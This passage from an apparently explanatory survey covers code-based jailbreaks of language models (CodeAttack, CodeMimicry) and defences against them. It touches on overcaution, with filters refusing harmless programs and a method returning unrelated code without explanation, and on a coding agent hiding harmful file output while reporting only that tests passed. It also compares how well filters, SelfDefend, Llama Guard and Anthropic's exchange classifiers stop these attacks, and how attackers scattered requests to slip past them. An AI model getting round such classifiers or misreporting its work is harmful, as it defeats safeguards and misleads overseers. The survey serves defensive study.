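The coding scores come from HumanEval, the function-completion test introduced with Codex, and a similar set called MBPP, or from extended versions of the two. Zhou and colleagues found small losses on eight of their nine models and a gain on the other. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B's average single-attempt score fell from 53.7 to 46.9 percent. Training the model to rank harmless code above harmful code probably wasn't the cause, since the version trained on refusals alone fell slightly further, to 45.2 percent. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 49.3 to 51.5 percent, perhaps because the researchers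 also trained it on 40,000 ordinary programming tasks.

Their method's safe reply is unrelated code. If the model mistakes a harmless request for a malicious one when it can only write code, the programmer gets working code for some other purpose and no explanation. Neither a refusal count nor a benchmark of easy functions would reveal this problem. A code editor could handle it better by letting the model return a marked refusal, which the editor would display as a message.

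HumanEval tests whether a model still completes harmless unfinished programs, so a model that refused them all would score zero. But its tasks look nothing like an attack, because they require a working function and have no question stored in a variable or empty list to fill with sentences. XSTest uses alarming wording, but in chat prompts rather than code. A model could do well on both and still refuse the bread program, or any real program that needs prose filled in, such as a quiz, a help menu or test data for a content filter.

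Measuring this would take little work. The attack designs already exist, and running them with harmless questions would give a false-refusal rate for each. Liang's group already had 50 harmless programs from their study of activations. If those programs weren't in the training data, running them through the fine-tuned model and the model with circuit breakers would have shown roughly how much of the drop from 90 percent came from refusing programs of that kind whether or not they were harmful.

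## Filters and checks around the model

Developers can also put separate checks around a model without changing it. A check can examine a request before the model receives it, run beside the model while it works, or examine the answer before the user gets it. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a small safety filter for Russian-language services, points out that developers can update such a filter without retraining the assistant.

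The text a check receives depends on whether it screens the request or the answer. In the bread example, a check on the request receives a program with one list of words and one empty list, while a check on the answer receives a program that stores sentences about flour and yeast, possibly without the question they answer.

### Changing the prompt

In 2024, Ren and colleagues tested the stack version of CodeAttack against two defences that alter the prompt. In the first, GPT-4 paraphrases the prompt. The second, SmoothLLM, randomly changes characters in copies of the prompt and checks the model's answers. They tried three versions of SmoothLLM, which insert characters, replace scattered characters, or replace a whole block. Both defences assume that a jailbreak stops working when its exact wording changes, which is often true of the computer-optimized strings that Zou's group used. The table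 gives CodeAttack's success rates in percent.

| Model | No defence | Paraphrase | Insert | Replace | Replace a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 84 | 84 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 86 | 84 | 34 | 52 | 40 |
| Claude-1 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Claude-2 | 86 | 80 | 86 | 86 | 84 |
| CodeLlama-70b | 86 | 74 | 82 | 86 | 84 |

Paraphrasing lowered CodeAttack's success rate by at most 12 points and made no difference on two models. A reworded program still sets the same task, and a model can usually follow code with a few wrong characters, so the attack doesn't depend on an exact string.

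The exception was GPT-4-1106, where random insertion lowered the success rate from 86 to 34 percent. SmoothLLM checks replies by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal", and Ren's group noticed that this model tended to use such phrases even in harmful answers. The search may have caused much of the drop. The random changes probably contributed too, since the three versions left different success rates. Separating the two effects would require running the same search on replies to the unaltered prompt. The search would also flag harmless answers that contain these phrases, such as an explanation of where parking is illegal.

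### Measuring how predictable the prompt is

A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model predicts poorly. For a text of T tokens, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity would be 10. Strings of random characters score far higher, so the filter works well against jailbreaks that contain them.

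CodeMimicry's programs are fluent Python written by a language model, so they should be easy to predict. Liang and colleagues found in 2026 that a perplexity filter lowered the attack's success rate by at most 6 percentage points on each of eight models. With the filter on, the attack still succeeded between 84 and 100 percent of the time.

The filter's threshold was the average perplexity of the AdvBench questions. Some of those questions must score above that average, so the filter would have blocked some plainly worded questions but let through most of the programs that hid harmful questions.

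### Removing comments

Removing comments and documentation strings (the notes that describe what a function does) worked much better than measuring perplexity. Liang's group tested this simple text filter on two Llama models and GPT-4o. The rates below are percentages before and after removal.

| Model | CodeMimicry | CodeAttack | CodeChameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90 → 20 | 36 → 8 | 94 → 34 |
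| Llama-3.1-70B | 96 → 22 | 62 → 2 | 48 → 40 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98 → 26 | 44 → 0 | 80 → 58 |

CodeChameleon lost much less than the others on the two Llama models, perhaps because more of its instructions are outside the comments. CodeMimicry still succeeded on at least one question in five, so a model can infer what to write from a program's names and structure alone.

A filter that deletes comments would also remove the instructions ordinary programmers write for the model. Suppose a programmer writes an empty function called "get_orders" with the comment "return the ten most recent orders, newest first". Without the comment, the prompt wouldn't specify how many orders to return or how to sort them. On HumanEval, the filter would likewise delete the description of what each function should do.

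Liang and colleagues measured the drop in attacks but not the harm to ordinary programming. Running HumanEval through the filter would give a first estimate of that harm, and scores would probably fall substantially. A developer could reduce this harm by removing comments only from requests that another check had flagged, or by keeping the comments and having a second model read them.

### Asking a second model about the request

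SelfDefend uses a second model to examine a request for harmful intent. Liang and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o as the second model. CodeMimicry's average success rate across the eight target models fell to 9 percent, compared with 96 percent without a defence. The rates for individual models ranged from 4 to 14 percent.

GPT-4o, which was also one of the targets, gave harmful answers to 45 of the 50 questions on its own, but only 6 got through when a second copy checked the requests. GPT-4o could therefore recognize most of these requests as harmful when asked to judge them, even though it complied when asked to complete the code. The result fits the completion explanation, because the judging task leaves no program to finish. But that task also puts the program inside an ordinary English question about safety, so distance from the safety training could also explain the result.

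Checking a prompt's intent has an advantage over checking its surface form. An attacker can change the prompt's wording, order, programming language and fluency, but the target model must still recover the hidden question, or its answer will be useless to the attacker. A checker that reads code as well as the target does should usually be able to recover the question too. Paraphrasing and perplexity filters don't recover it. However, a small model guarding a much stronger one could miss requests that the stronger model can interpret.

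Liang's group gave no false-alarm rate for SelfDefend, so it may have blocked many harmless programs too. They also didn't say whether CodeMimicry could revise its programs after SelfDefend blocked them. If it couldn't, a persistent attacker might succeed more often than 4 to 14 percent of the time.

### Checking the answer

OpenAI's moderation endpoint rates text for harmful content. When Ren and colleagues used it to check the models' answers to CodeAttack in 2024, it lowered the attack's success rate by 8 percentage points on CodeLlama-70b, by 2 on GPT-3.5 and both Claude models, and not at all on GPT-4-1106. They didn't report how many of the same answers it would have caught if they had been written in ordinary prose, so the code format may not be the main reason it missed them.

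Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, did a little better against CodeMimicry in 2026, but attacks still succeeded 76 to 92 percent of the time. Liang's group gave it both the prompt and the response, while SelfDefend checked only the request. Even so, Llama Guard let through nearly ten times as many attacks as SelfDefend on average.

This complicates the case for examining intent, because Llama Guard is also supposed to classify text by its meaning. But Llama Guard is much smaller than GPT-4o, and it sorts text into fixed categories of harm instead of assessing the writer's intent. Either difference could explain the gap. Testing a model of Llama Guard's size with GPT-4o's instructions would help separate the effect of size from that of the instructions.

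Independent tests suggest that Llama Guard has trouble with code more generally. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested several versions on requests for biased or insecure code, which is a different problem from questions hidden in programs. Llama Guard 4 caught 10 percent of requests for biased code and 31 percent of requests for insecure code, with few false alarms. A smaller, 1-billion-parameter version caught 46 percent of each but also flagged about 46 percent of harmless requests, so it did no better than guessing.

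### Anthropic's exchange classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a system that reads requests and answers together. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system, which used one classifier to check the request and another to check the answer as the model wrote it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is and isn't allowed.

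*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in further testing, attackers got past classifiers that checked the request and the answer separately. Some scattered a harmful request through a larger body of text, such as a codebase, and had the model put it back together. Others had the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that it made sense only alongside the request. The request and the answer could each look harmless when checked alone.

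Anthropic replaced the request classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the request first and then keeps checking the answer in the context of the request. The researchers dropped the separate answer classifier in their test. The exchange classifier helps with requests split into scattered pieces because the model often reassembles the pieces in its reply, where the harmful content is easier to detect.

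Because the exchange classifier was expensive, they then put a cheaper classifier in front of it, so that it had to read only suspicious exchanges. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe on the guarded model's own activations. The probe costs almost nothing because the model has already computed them. It sends about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a second classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

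$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Cunningham and colleagues had people try to make each system answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a vulnerability as serious when a single method got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Computing cost, first design = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Refusals in live traffic (%) |
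|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

The exchange classifier had fewer than half as many vulnerabilities per attempt as the separate classifiers, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. The time attackers needed is further evidence of improvement. Four methods got answers to all eight questions from the older system with separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one method did so with the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

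Attackers found no such universal method against the final system in about 1,700 hours, but that doesn't prove that none exists. Experts working outside the main test used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal methods against the two-stage system without the probe.

The results don't show how well the classifiers handle CodeAttack or CodeMimicry. Anthropic says the classifiers target requests scattered through code, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report a separate success rate for them. The tests also covered only weapons capable of mass harm. Most AdvBench questions concern other subjects, such as fraud or hacking, which these classifiers aren't designed to block.

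Scattering a request can make the answer worse as well as harder to detect. Cunningham's group tested two such methods, which also disguised the answer, on difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74 percent to 32 percent with one and to 49 percent with the other. The researchers were not much reassured, because the difference between the methods suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

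### False alarms and computing cost

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system adds about 1 percent to the cost of running the model, down from 23.7 percent for the first generation, and refuses 0.05 percent of harmless requests, down from 0.38 percent. The comparison in the table supports the cost saving well, but there refusals fell by about a third instead of the 87 percent that Anthropic reports. The drop is smaller because the older design refused only 0.073 percent of live traffic when Cunningham's group rebuilt it.

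A refusal rate of 0.05 percent is one request in 2,000, but the refusals are unlikely to be spread evenly. If 1 percent of requests concerned chemistry or biology and all the refusals fell among them, one in twenty of those requests would be refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did, but they give no separate rate for programmers.

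In November 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases* that its filters could detect harmful content in comments, variable and function names, and strings. Those are the main places where someone could hide a harmful request in code, but the announcement gives no detection rate.

Such a filter could block legitimate work. In an example from AWS's *Code domain support*, the filter blocks a request to complete a function described as finding films that contain nudity. A programmer building parental controls for a streaming service might need that function.

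*Poly-Guard* measured Amazon's filter a few months before the update, on requests for insecure code. It caught 31 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 28 percent of the harmless ones. When it also received the model's answer, it caught 71 percent but wrongly flagged 60 percent. The added context mostly made the filter flag more requests, both harmful and harmless, so reading the whole exchange doesn't help much unless the filter can use it well. As in safety training, harmless examples in the same disguises as the harmful ones may help. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* uses such examples for disguised Russian text.

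AWS warns on its security blog that decoding every suspicious string before checking it would take more computing power and produce false alarms on product codes and ordinary programs, which often contain text that looks encoded.

Checks can also slow a coding tool down. HKU SPACE's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows*, a republished AWS post, describes a team of 15 programmers whose code completions stall because the filter runs after every 50 characters, so a 5,000-character function triggers 100 checks. Checking less often would be cheaper, but more of a harmful answer could reach the user before the filter stopped it.

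### When the harmful text is in a file

A coding agent may write harmful text to a file and then report only that the tests passed. *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents* points out that a classifier can miss this text if it reads just the user's first instruction and the agent's final reply. An exchange classifier could also miss it if its record left out the agent's edits.

The check therefore has to cover the files an agent creates or changes, along with the error messages and other files that show why it changed them. That is far more text than a chat message and a reply, and most of it will be ordinary code.
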